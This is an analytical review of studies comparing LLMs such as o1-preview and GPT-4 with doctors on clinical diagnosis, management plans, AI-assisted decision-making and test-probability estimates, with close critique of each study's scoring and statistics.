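o1 took part in both studies. It succeeded on 67 percent of the Boston emergency patients at triage, yet it failed more than 80 percent of the MSD Manual's differential questions. The tasks were different. Wrong diagnoses on an emergency list cost nothing, while on an MSD question a single wrong selection was enough to fail. The cannot-miss score is equally forgiving of extra diagnoses. o1 can be good at including the right disease and poor at deciding exactly which others to rule out.

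Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, which probably worsened the performance of models such as Claude 4.5 Opus that can answer with or without intermediate reasoning steps. That doesn't explain o1's failures, because o1 always uses intermediate reasoning steps.

Both studies found that models diagnose better with more information, and the gains in accuracy were similar. o1 gained about 15 percentage points between triage and admission in the emergency test. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, which used 104 difficult cases, o1-preview's leading diagnosis was right in 40 percent of cases after the history and examination and in 54 percent after basic tests. Lower accuracy at the start of a case is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

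The failure rates also don't show whether doctors would do better. The study tested no doctors, and the paper says it was not designed to answer that question. Still, Marc Succi, its senior author, told Medical Economics in *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the models can't yet reason with limited information the way a doctor can. He also saw little progress on the differential since his group's first study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* by Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023). ChatGPT scored 60 percent on the differential in that study, with partial credit. The newer models' 75 percent is a fair improvement, though the sets of cases were not identical.

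Succi makes a stronger point when he says that the early differential matters because it determines which tests a patient gets and how quickly. A model that leaves out a stroke may delay urgent treatment, while one that adds five unlikely diseases may cause unnecessary scans. The all-or-nothing failure rate counts both as the same error, so it can't show that the models settled on one answer too early. Counting omissions and extras separately, and having doctors answer the same questions, would show whether the models' early lists are less safe than a doctor's.

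## Decisions about treatment and next steps

Brodeur and colleagues tested how well o1-preview decides what to do next for a patient, using five written cases called Grey Matters. Its median score was 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for doctors using conventional resources. Much of that gap probably reflects better answers from the model, but the scoring favoured thorough writing, and the doctors, who were tested in an earlier study, had limited time.

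### Several reasonable plans for one patient

Researchers use the term management reasoning for decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. Several plans may be reasonable, and nothing can confirm which one was best in the way that a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis.

The doctors' scores come from a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025). *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives the example of a hospital patient with a two-centimetre lump in the upper lung, found by chance. A lump like this has a high chance of being cancer. The best next step depends on the patient and the health system, and waiting carries its own risks. If the patient is unlikely to come back, the best step may be an immediate biopsy. In a health system that reliably arranges follow-up, the biopsy can wait until after discharge. Someone who dreads invasive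 procedures might have a PET scan instead, and someone with a short life expectancy might only need repeated scans.

Management plans are hard to score. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) notes that there are many validated measures of diagnostic reasoning but little work on evaluating management.

### Five cases and their checklists

Goh and colleagues adapted the five cases for the trial from Grey Matters, a series on the American College of Physicians podcast Core IM about decisions with no clear right answer. For each case, a member of the study team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field wrote a scoring checklist, revising it over several rounds until they agreed. These are the "25 physician experts" in the *Science* paper, five for each case.

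The panels gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, and Goh and colleagues set no threshold for good care. A score of 40 percent therefore cannot be read as a pass or a fail.

Goh and colleagues print one case in full in their supplement. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has had emergency surgery to remove her gallbladder. The next day, her heart monitor shows three short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause blood clots and strokes. On the fourth day, another episode lasts two hours. The case has 23 points.

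| Question | Points | How to earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Any more tests or treatment on day one? | 4 | One each for a low preventive dose of blood thinner and a thyroid test; up to two for a heart ultrasound, checking blood salts or looking for triggers such as pain |
| Start a full-dose blood thinner on day four, and what would influence the decision? | 9 | Two for yes; two for the patient's preference; two for a stroke risk score; up to three for other factors |
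| Which blood thinner? | 3 | Three for any of five suitable drugs; one for a heparin drip |
| Send her home with a heart monitor, and why? | 7 | One for yes; one for the type; up to five for factors in the choice and uses of the results |

A doctor who answered only "yes, apixaban, yes, a Holter monitor" would match the panel's choices on the last three questions but score 7 out of 23, or 30 percent. The other 16 points are for naming further tests, risks and considerations. The doctors' low median therefore doesn't mean they made the wrong decision two times out of three.

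Goh and colleagues also print two doctors' answers. One was about 450 words long and scored 21, while the other was about 100 words long and scored 8. The doctor who wrote the shorter answer decided against the full-dose blood thinner because the patient had just had surgery and the episodes had been short. The checklist gives no points for a reasoned decision against the drug, which is odd because the test was built around decisions with several defensible answers.

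GPT-4's printed answer left the same decision open on the grounds that it was "challenging to make a definitive recommendation" without more information. Its choice of drug was also based partly on mild kidney disease, which is not in the case, and the checklist does not deduct points for invented facts.

### How the doctors took the test

Goh and colleagues recruited 92 doctors through Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia between November 2023 and April 2024. Sixty-seven were attending physicians and 25 were residents. About three-quarters worked in internal medicine, and most of the rest in emergency medicine. The researchers randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the other half to use their usual references alone.

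Each doctor had one hour for up to five cases and was told to put quality ahead of finishing them all. The cases came in sections, and the doctors couldn't go back and change an answer after learning more. They completed 375 cases, 178 with GPT-4 and 197 without. Two of three graders scored each answer without knowing which group it came from.

Doctors averaged 43.0 percent with GPT-4 and 35.7 percent without it. The gain was 6.5 points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 10.2) after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 percent, about the same as the doctors who used it.

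One blinded reviewer also judged that 7.7 percent of the doctors' answers in the GPT-4 group and 7.5 percent in the other group could cause severe harm or death. GPT-4 helped doctors score higher without noticeably changing how safe their answers were. Brodeur and colleagues report no harm ratings for o1-preview.

### o1-preview's lead

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview each case three times, and two internists scored its answers with the same checklists.

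| | Answers scored | Median score (middle half) | o1-preview's modelled lead, in points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 15 | 89% (79 to 91) | |
| GPT-4 alone | 25 | 42% (33 to 52) | 41.0 (28.7 to 53.4) |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 178 | 41% (31 to 54) | 41.9 (31.8 to 52.0) |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 197 | 34% (23 to 48) | 48.4 (38.3 to 58.5) |

The modelled leads come from a linear mixed-effects model, which works like the regression for the emergency patients but predicts a score instead of the odds of success:

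score = a + b(group) + u(case) + v(participant) + error

Here b is the difference between groups, and u again accounts for some cases being harder than others. This matters because not every doctor finished all five cases, so the groups had slightly different mixtures of cases. The new term, v, accounts for similarities among one person's answers, such as if a doctor always wrote two lines. The statistical model treats all of o1-preview's answers as coming from a single participant.

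The 48.4-point lead is smaller than the 55 points between the medians mainly because the statistical model compares averages. The interval around the lead excludes small differences, but the test has only five cases. The statistical model accounts for some cases being harder for everyone, but not for o1-preview being unusually good at some cases and ordinary at others, so the lead could fall outside the interval with five different cases.

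### A checklist that only adds points

Allen Li's main objection, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, is that the checklists reward listing more items. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items and has no penalty for needless or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. Li argues that a focused answer can't score as high as a long one, even if it is better reasoned.

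Suppose a 68-year-old smoker has lost nine kilos and is coughing up blood. An invented checklist for weight loss gives one point each for a chest scan, an abdominal scan, a blood count, a kidney test, a thyroid test, a diabetes test, an HIV test, a colonoscopy, asking about depression, and asking about food. Doctor A suspects lung cancer and orders an urgent chest scan, a blood count, and the kidney test needed before the scan. Everything else can wait for the result. Model B names nine of the ten items without ranking them by urgency, and adds seven tests the patient doesn't need, including a bone marrow biopsy.

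| | Doctor A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items named | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Needless extra tests | 0 | 7 |
| Score with nothing subtracted | 30% | 90% |
| Score with one point off for each extra test | 30% | 20% |

Doctor A has the better plan but scores 60 points lower on a checklist that only adds. A penalty reverses the order.

The real checklists partly protect against this. Li acknowledges that a question about antibiotics explicitly gives zero for clinically wrong choices, although a zero doesn't cancel points earned elsewhere. The atrial fibrillation case caps the points for several parts, so a fourth or fifth test on the first day may add nothing to the score. Its question about which drug to use also distinguishes good choices from poorer ones.

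GPT-4 could also write at length but scored only 42 percent, which is another reason to doubt that listing explains everything. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4's answer in the printed case was only about 300 words long, shorter than the best doctor's. o1-preview may have written much more. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that o1-preview tended towards verbosity and that this could have raised its scores. They don't mention this in the *Science* paper's discussion of limitations.

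Part of GPT-4's benefit in the trial may have come from longer answers. In the 2024 version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues warned that doctors using GPT-4 might have scored better "merely through verbosity alone". For the published version, they adjusted for the number of characters in each answer, and the benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. Each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points.

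At that rate, o1-preview would have needed to write about 16,000 more characters per case than the doctors (roughly 2,700 words) to gain 48.4 points from length alone. That would be a very long answer to a handful of questions. However, the rate comes from doctors' answers, and a bare list of tests can fit more checklist items into 100 characters than a doctor's sentences do. Length probably explains a substantial part of o1-preview's lead over doctors, but not most of it.

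### What the earlier scores can hide

Li also objects that the doctors' results are historical controls. In the introduction to his letter, he says the earlier doctors worked on different cases. That is wrong for Grey Matters, where o1-preview and the doctors had the same five cases, though several other things differed.

The two internists who scored o1-preview had not graded the trial, and they knew that all the answers came from the model. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71), but both could still have been too generous. The checklists limit how generous a grader can be, so generous grading is unlikely to have added 40 points. It could easily have added a few, for example when a grader had to decide whether "assess bleeding risk" counts as naming a particular risk score.

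Doctors with conventional resources spent an average of 11.5 minutes on each case, and each additional minute was associated with a score 0.6 points higher. At that rate, doubling the time would have added about seven points. This is only a rough estimate because the doctors who took longer may simply have been more careful.

It is harder to estimate how much effort the doctors put in. Attending physicians received $200 and residents $100, and no patient depended on their answers. As with the virtual patients, the doctors may also not have written down their reasons. A doctor who writes only "start apixaban" gets no points for having considered the patient's bleeding risk and preferences.

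The doctors received each case in sections, but GPT-4's printed prompt contains the whole atrial fibrillation case and all the questions at once. GPT-4 therefore had information about the two-hour episode on day four and the choice of blood thinner before it answered the first question. Brodeur and colleagues reused the trial's prompt, so o1-preview probably had the same advantage.

Time pressure, effort and the order of information can't explain the 41-point lead over GPT-4, because GPT-4 had no hour limit and received all the information at once. Different graders, longer answers and better answers could still explain it. The comparison with GPT-4 is therefore better evidence that models have improved than the comparison with doctors is that o1-preview outperforms people. It supports the narrower conclusion that o1-preview includes far more of what experts want in a plan.

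Blind scoring of the old and new answers together would help here, as it would have with the virtual patients, but it wouldn't control for differences in time or effort. For that, researchers would need doctors and a model to work through more than five new cases in the same period, with the same information in the same order, the same length limit, and enough time to write a full plan. The graders shouldn't know who wrote each answer, and they should subtract points for harmful and unnecessary steps.

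### The case for doctors' judgement

Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies management reasoning, thinks doctors are still better than AI at deciding on treatment and next steps. In *Dr. ChatGPT is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems* (2026), an article for The Conversation, he accepts that AI has caught up with or passed doctors at many diagnoses. He says this is because both diagnose by matching symptoms to familiar patterns, whereas management means setting priorities for a particular person.

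Parsons gives the example of two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. He cites a long-term study in which fewer than three in 100 men died of prostate cancer within 15 years, whichever option they chose, although the cancer spread about twice as often in those who were monitored. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear living with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate danger, and has watched a friend suffer after radiation. His doctor recommends monitoring.

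The example shows well why one diagnosis can lead to two good plans, but not that an LLM would choose worse if told about Marcus's anxiety or Tomás's heart. Parsons cites no test in which doctors outscored an AI at management. He co-authored the Grey Matters trial, where GPT-4 alone scored somewhat higher than doctors with conventional resources, though the difference wasn't significant. His article mentions o1's diagnostic results but not o1-preview's 89 percent on management.

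That score doesn't refute him either. The atrial fibrillation checklist gives two points for saying that the patient's preference matters. The case doesn't include her preference, and nobody has to find it out, explain her stroke risk to her or notice whether she is frightened. If a doctor's advantage lies in knowing the patient and talking things through, Grey Matters couldn't have measured it.

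### Counting harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a later benchmark that corrects the most obvious fault in the checklists by counting bad recommendations as well as good ones. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Its senior authors, Adam Rodman, Jonathan Chen and Ethan Goh, also co-authored the *Science* paper.

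For every case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. The patient should have any action rated 7 or higher, so leaving one out counts as an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Actions rated in between carry no penalty. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

In the 2026 update, advice from the 24 main systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. This somewhat weakens Li's objection to a checklist that rewards thoroughness, because a thorough answer can protect a patient from the most common kind of severe error.

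The benchmark's main score combines precision, the share of recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the answer included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If every item counts equally, Doctor A in the weight-loss example has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 30 percent, for an F1 of 46 percent. Model B has 56 and 90 percent, for an F1 of 69 percent. Model B's longer list still scores higher, but its lead is 23 points on F1, compared with 60 on recall. Wu and colleagues also weight each item by the harm at stake, so forgetting to ask about food would lower the score much less than forgetting the chest scan.

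They then ran a randomised study with the same-time comparison that Grey Matters lacks. In it, 101 generalist attending physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Doctors did better with AI available, but still scored below the leading LLMs working alone on the same 100 cases. All plans were scored the same way, with penalties for inappropriate advice. This study supports the claim that current models can outscore generalists on written management plans more strongly than the 89 percent figure does.

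Its scoring still favours explicit writing, because the LLM that graded the answers often marked an action as missing when it was only implied. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may take for granted. The LLM agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, so the problem is less its accuracy than what the answers left unstated. The cases were also mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient clinics, very different from emergency room cases.

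Unnecessary testing remains largely unmeasured. Wu and colleagues told the raters to consider medical harm and ignore cost, and many wasteful actions received middle ratings, which carried no penalty. A plan like the 30-entry one for Crohn's disease could therefore lose few points if most of its blood tests were unnecessary but harmless. The benchmark by Nori and colleagues includes the cost of tests, but it scores diagnoses rather than treatment plans.

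## Six unpublished cases and the question of doctors working with AI

On six diagnostic cases that researchers have kept private since the 1990s, o1-preview's median score was 97 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors using conventional resources. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The doctors' scores come from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, who also found, to their surprise, that GPT-4 alone did better than doctors using it.

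### From 105 cases to six

The cases come from *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), which tested the commercial programs Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases. Ten expert clinicians wrote the case summaries about actual patients. The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases. On average, they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable, though each also added about two per case that the experts found relevant but had not considered. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were for doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest.

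Some doctors could apparently pick out a correct diagnosis from a program's suggestions. In Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, 108 doctors used a diagnostic decision support program on written cases. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when the program displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions. But no group worked without the program, so we can't tell from this study how much it helped.

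For the 2024 trial, four doctors on Goh's team each read at least 50 of the 105 cases. They rejected very simple and extremely rare cases, and settled on six because nobody in the pilot tests finished more than that in an hour. They also replaced phrases that would give a diagnosis away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a "purple, red, lacy rash".

Nobody has published the full set of cases, so memorisation is a much smaller worry here than with the NEJM's puzzles. Goh and colleagues published a sample case with its scoring in October 2024, after o1-preview's release, but newer models may have been trained on it.

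### What the score rewards

Each participant lists three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the cases and the scoring in *From Tool to Teammate*, which gives the maximum score as 19 points.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 (one each) |
| Findings that support them | 6 (up to two for each diagnosis) |
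| Findings that count against them | 6 (up to two for each diagnosis) |
| Final diagnosis | 2, or 1 if it is plausible or not specific enough |
| Next steps | 2 |

Only two of the 19 points depend on the final diagnosis, while 12 depend on the evidence. Suppose a doctor assessing the hypothetical woman with the blood clot lists a clot, a heart attack and pneumonia as possibilities. The doctor gives good evidence for and against the clot, makes it the final diagnosis and orders the right tests, but gives no evidence for or against the other two. That answer scores 11 out of 19, or 58 percent, even though the diagnosis and the plan are right. So the doctors' 74 percent doesn't mean they got a quarter of the diagnoses wrong.

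### A 20-point lead that was not significant

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview each case once. Its median score was 18.5 out of 19, compared with 14 for doctors using conventional resources.

| | Answers scored | Median score (middle half) | o1-preview's modelled lead, in points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6 | 97% (95 to 100) | |
| GPT-4 alone | 18 | 92% (82 to 97) | 4.4 (-19.0 to 27.7) |
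| Doctors with GPT-4 | 125 | 76% (66 to 87) | 18.6 (-2.0 to 39.3) |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 119 | 74% (63 to 84) | 20.2 (-0.4 to 40.9) |

The modelled leads come from the same kind of mixed-effects model used in the management experiment. The interval in the last row extends about 20.7 points on either side of the estimate, so the standard error is about 10.5 (20.7 / 1.96). The lead of 20.2 points is 1.92 standard errors, just under the 1.96 needed for significance, and P is 0.055.

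Having a single answer per case made the interval much wider than it had to be. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brodeur and colleagues also had one answer for each management case, and the interval for o1-preview's lead over doctors with conventional resources extended 17.3 points either side. For *Science* they collected three answers per case, and this margin shrank to 10.1 points, almost exactly 17.3 divided by √3. Three answers per case here would reduce the margin from 20.7 points to about 12, and a lead of 20 points would then be clearly significant. In the 2024 trial, which had three answers per case, GPT-4's smaller lead of 16 points over the same doctors was significant (interval 2 to 30, P = 0.03).

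The statistical model in its standard form also assumes that scores vary equally in every group. The doctors' scores varied widely while o1-preview's hardly varied, so the interval probably exaggerates the uncertainty about o1-preview on these six cases. But as with the management cases, the lead could be quite different on another set of patients.

o1-preview probably outscored the doctors on this test, but the experiment measured the size of its lead poorly. Brodeur and colleagues write that it "performed comparably" to them, which is an odd description of a 20-point lead. But the abstract's claim that the LLM outperformed doctors in all experiments is too strong for this one. The cases were also too easy to show a difference between o1-preview and GPT-4, because GPT-4's median of 92 percent left only eight points to gain.

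The comparison between GPT-4 and the doctors is more reliable than the comparisons with o1-preview. Goh and colleagues mixed GPT-4's answers with the doctors' before grading, and the graders didn't know which group an answer came from. Adam Rodman and Zahir Kanjee knew they were scoring o1-preview, and the agreement between their scores was only 0.42, measured by kappa.

### Why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little

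The trial included 50 doctors, 26 of them attending physicians and 24 residents, and 44 of the 50 worked in internal medicine. As in the management trial, a randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Everyone had an hour. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (confidence interval -4 to 8), but neither that difference nor the difference in time per case was significant. Their median score was 76 percent, and they would have scored about 92 percent by copying out GPT-4's answers.

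Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors didn't know how to use GPT-4 well. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a prompt they had refined over several rounds, whereas the doctors had no training, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM once or never. A doctor who treats a chatbot as a search engine and types "causes of lacy rash" gets a general list, not an analysis of the patient. Doctors who used LLMs more than monthly scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored half a point lower. That fits the explanation, but the intervals (-7 to 16 and -8 to 7) are far too wide to confirm it.

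Doctors may also have rejected correct advice because they had already made up their minds. Goh and colleagues didn't record what the doctors thought before consulting GPT-4, so the scores can't show how often this happened.

A more mundane explanation is that doctors read all of GPT-4's evidence but wrote down only some of it. Written evidence was worth 12 of the 19 points, so this could explain much of the gap. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of an at least partly correct answer. That difference wasn't significant (interval 0.9 to 4.0), but GPT-4 may have helped doctors name the disease more than the total scores indicate.

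Wei Xing suggested nearly the opposite in comments to the Science Media Centre, saying that doctors "may unconsciously defer" to the AI. Xing based this on the management cases, where doctors with GPT-4 scored 41 percent, GPT-4 alone scored 42 and doctors without it scored 34. But similar median scores don't show that the doctors and GPT-4 gave similar answers. Deference also can't explain the diagnostic trial, where doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

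### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Average scores can't show whether doctors reject too much advice or accept too much. If each case has one right diagnosis, the effect of advice on a doctor's accuracy is

change in accuracy = (p × f) − (q × g)

Here p is the share of cases that only the AI gets right, and f is how often the doctor accepts its advice on them. Likewise, q is the share that only the doctor gets right, and g is how often the doctor gives up a correct answer on those. In an invented example, a doctor working alone is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80. Only the AI is right on 20 cases, and only the doctor on 10.

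| How the doctor treats advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Accepts half, good or bad | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Accepts little, but never bad advice | 25% | 0% | 75 |
| Accepts all of it | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Always knows which is right | 100% | 0% | 90 |

Of the two doctors who score 75, one needs to be more sceptical of the AI and the other needs to trust it more. To tell them apart, researchers need each doctor's answer before seeing the AI's advice, the advice given and the doctor's final answer, along with enough cases in which the advice is wrong. A transcript of the chat would also show whether the doctor gave the AI the whole case or only a narrow question.

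### Who should answer first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues collected much of this evidence with the same six cases. The final version of their study, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), covers 70 doctors who used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. This version was meant to analyse the case independently, compare its answer with the doctor's, and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's answer first. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and revised their answers after reading the AI's.

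Those 43 doctors averaged 75 percent on their first answers and 82 percent on their revised answers. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85 percent. The AI alone scored 90 percent according to the abstract and 87 percent according to the results section. Its score was not significantly higher than that of the doctors who used it.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 percent better (interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues think advice is more persuasive before a doctor has formed an opinion. This helps when the advice is as good as it was on these cases.

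When doctors who had answered first read the AI's answer and revised their own, their scores on those two parts rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look at the case.

The doctors were asked to answer first, and they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. This seems to have influenced the AI, despite its instructions to work independently. In a sample of 29 cases, its answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent in matching cases where it had not seen a doctor's answer. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, so software could withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has finished.

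Everett and colleagues credit the special instructions for the improvement over the 2024 trial. They may be right, but no group used ordinary GPT-4, and other things had changed. According to the 2025 version of their paper, a team member showed the doctors how to paste in the entire case, which would prevent the search-engine problem. The doctors also had more experience with LLMs than those in the earlier trial.

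### Training and deliberately wrong advice

Training is an obvious remedy if doctors don't know how to use an LLM. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of 60 doctors, all trained in AI. This design can test whether an LLM helps trained doctors, but not how much of the benefit comes from the training. Measuring that would take four groups, one for each combination of training or no training and LLM or no LLM.

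Even doctors trained to use AI did worse when its advice was bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases.

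Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors affected only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the affected cases was about 28 points.

The study attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. But a doctor who recognised and ignored every error would also have scored lower than one given good advice, because they had less help. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't distinguish doctors who were misled from doctors who had no useful advice.

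An earlier experiment with mammograms suggests that wrong AI advice can mislead doctors as well as fail to help them. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 percent correctly. Both groups would probably have done better on the mammograms with wrong suggestions if they had ignored them.

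### Good and bad advice during a consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested both kinds of advice in one experiment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, based on 40 difficult cases. In 140 of these consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. At least one author lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

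The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6 percent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors without it couldn't look anything up, so the gain over a doctor with ordinary references would probably be smaller.

The assistant also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. Those consultations show how often doctors would have agreed with the assistant without seeing its answers. The first row of the table can be calculated from the published totals.

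| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the AI | AI's suggestions visible | AI's suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| When the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Seeing the suggestions raised doctors' agreement with the AI by about 18 points when it was right and by about 17 when it was wrong. The doctors apparently followed its advice about as readily either way, and benefited overall because the AI was right more often. They put a different diagnosis first in 16 of the 89 consultations where a correct suggestion was on the screen. Doctors seem to have rejected some good advice and, as Xing suggested, accepted some bad advice. However, the effect of wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and a larger study might find that doctors are more discerning.

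Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points. On the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 8 points. This pattern may exaggerate the benefit of using the assistant only on hard cases, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors often got wrong. If a few of those doctors did unusually badly on a case by chance, it would count as hard and the assisted doctors would seem to have gained a lot. On the easiest cases, the unassisted doctors had almost no room to do better, so chance alone could make the assistant look harmful. Difficulty ratings from doctors outside the experiment would show how much of the pattern is real.

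## Estimating the probability of disease before and after a test

In the last of the five experiments on written cases, Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Its estimates were usually closer to the published evidence than those of GPT-4 or of 553 clinicians. But most were still too high, and after a positive urine test its typical answer was more than 80 percentage points above the reference range.

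### How a test result changes a probability

The pretest probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test, and the posttest probability is the chance after the result. How far a result should move the estimate depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. These give a likelihood ratio (LR) for each result:

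LR of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A ratio of 10 means that the result is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication when a probability p is written as odds, p / (1 − p):

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The clinicians' answers come from a survey by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. One question described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 100 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05, or 20. The pretest odds are 1 to 999, so the posttest odds are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 percent. Put another way, among 1,000 people, the one with the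 disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

The clinicians' median answer was 95 percent. Many of them presumably took the specificity for the answer.

Doctors can find the posttest probability without arithmetic by using Fagan's nomogram, a chart described in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026). They draw a straight line from the pretest probability through the likelihood ratio to the posttest probability. The chart can't correct an inaccurate pretest estimate.

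### Four patients and one imaginary test

Brodeur and colleagues refer to five primary care cases, but the table in the 2025 version of their paper has only four. The survey explains the difference, because it had four patients plus the question about the imaginary test. The patients were:

- a 35-year-old smoker with fever, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and weak breath sounds low on the right, who might have pneumonia (chest X-ray)
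- a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms or particular risk factors for breast cancer (mammogram)
- a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors, who might have cardiac ischaemia, too little blood reaching the heart muscle (exercise stress test)
- a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, who might have a urinary tract infection (urine culture)

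Morgan and colleagues looked for pretest probabilities and test accuracy in recent systematic reviews. If they found none, they turned to studies that guidelines commonly cite. A panel of physicians then agreed on reference ranges. The posttest ranges match Bayes' rule. For pneumonia, a pretest probability of 25 to 42 percent and a likelihood ratio of 2.57 give a posttest probability of 46 to 65 percent.

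The clinicians filled in the survey on paper in 2018 and 2019, typically in 20 minutes and without reference aids. Morgan's team recruited them through group practices and residency programmes in seven states and Washington, DC, and only seven clinicians reported working in a rural practice, so Brodeur and colleagues are generous in calling them "nationally representative".

The researchers gave o1-preview each case 100 times. GPT-4's answers, also 100 per case, come from *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4's median answer to the question about the imaginary test was 2 percent, which is correct.

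The main text in *Science* gives no medians for this experiment, so the table uses those from the 2025 version.

| | Reference range | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the X-ray | 25 to 42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| After a positive result | 46 to 65% | 95% | 95% | 94.9% |
| After a negative result | 10 to 19% | 50% | 25% | 28.5% |
| Breast cancer, before the mammogram | 0.2 to 0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
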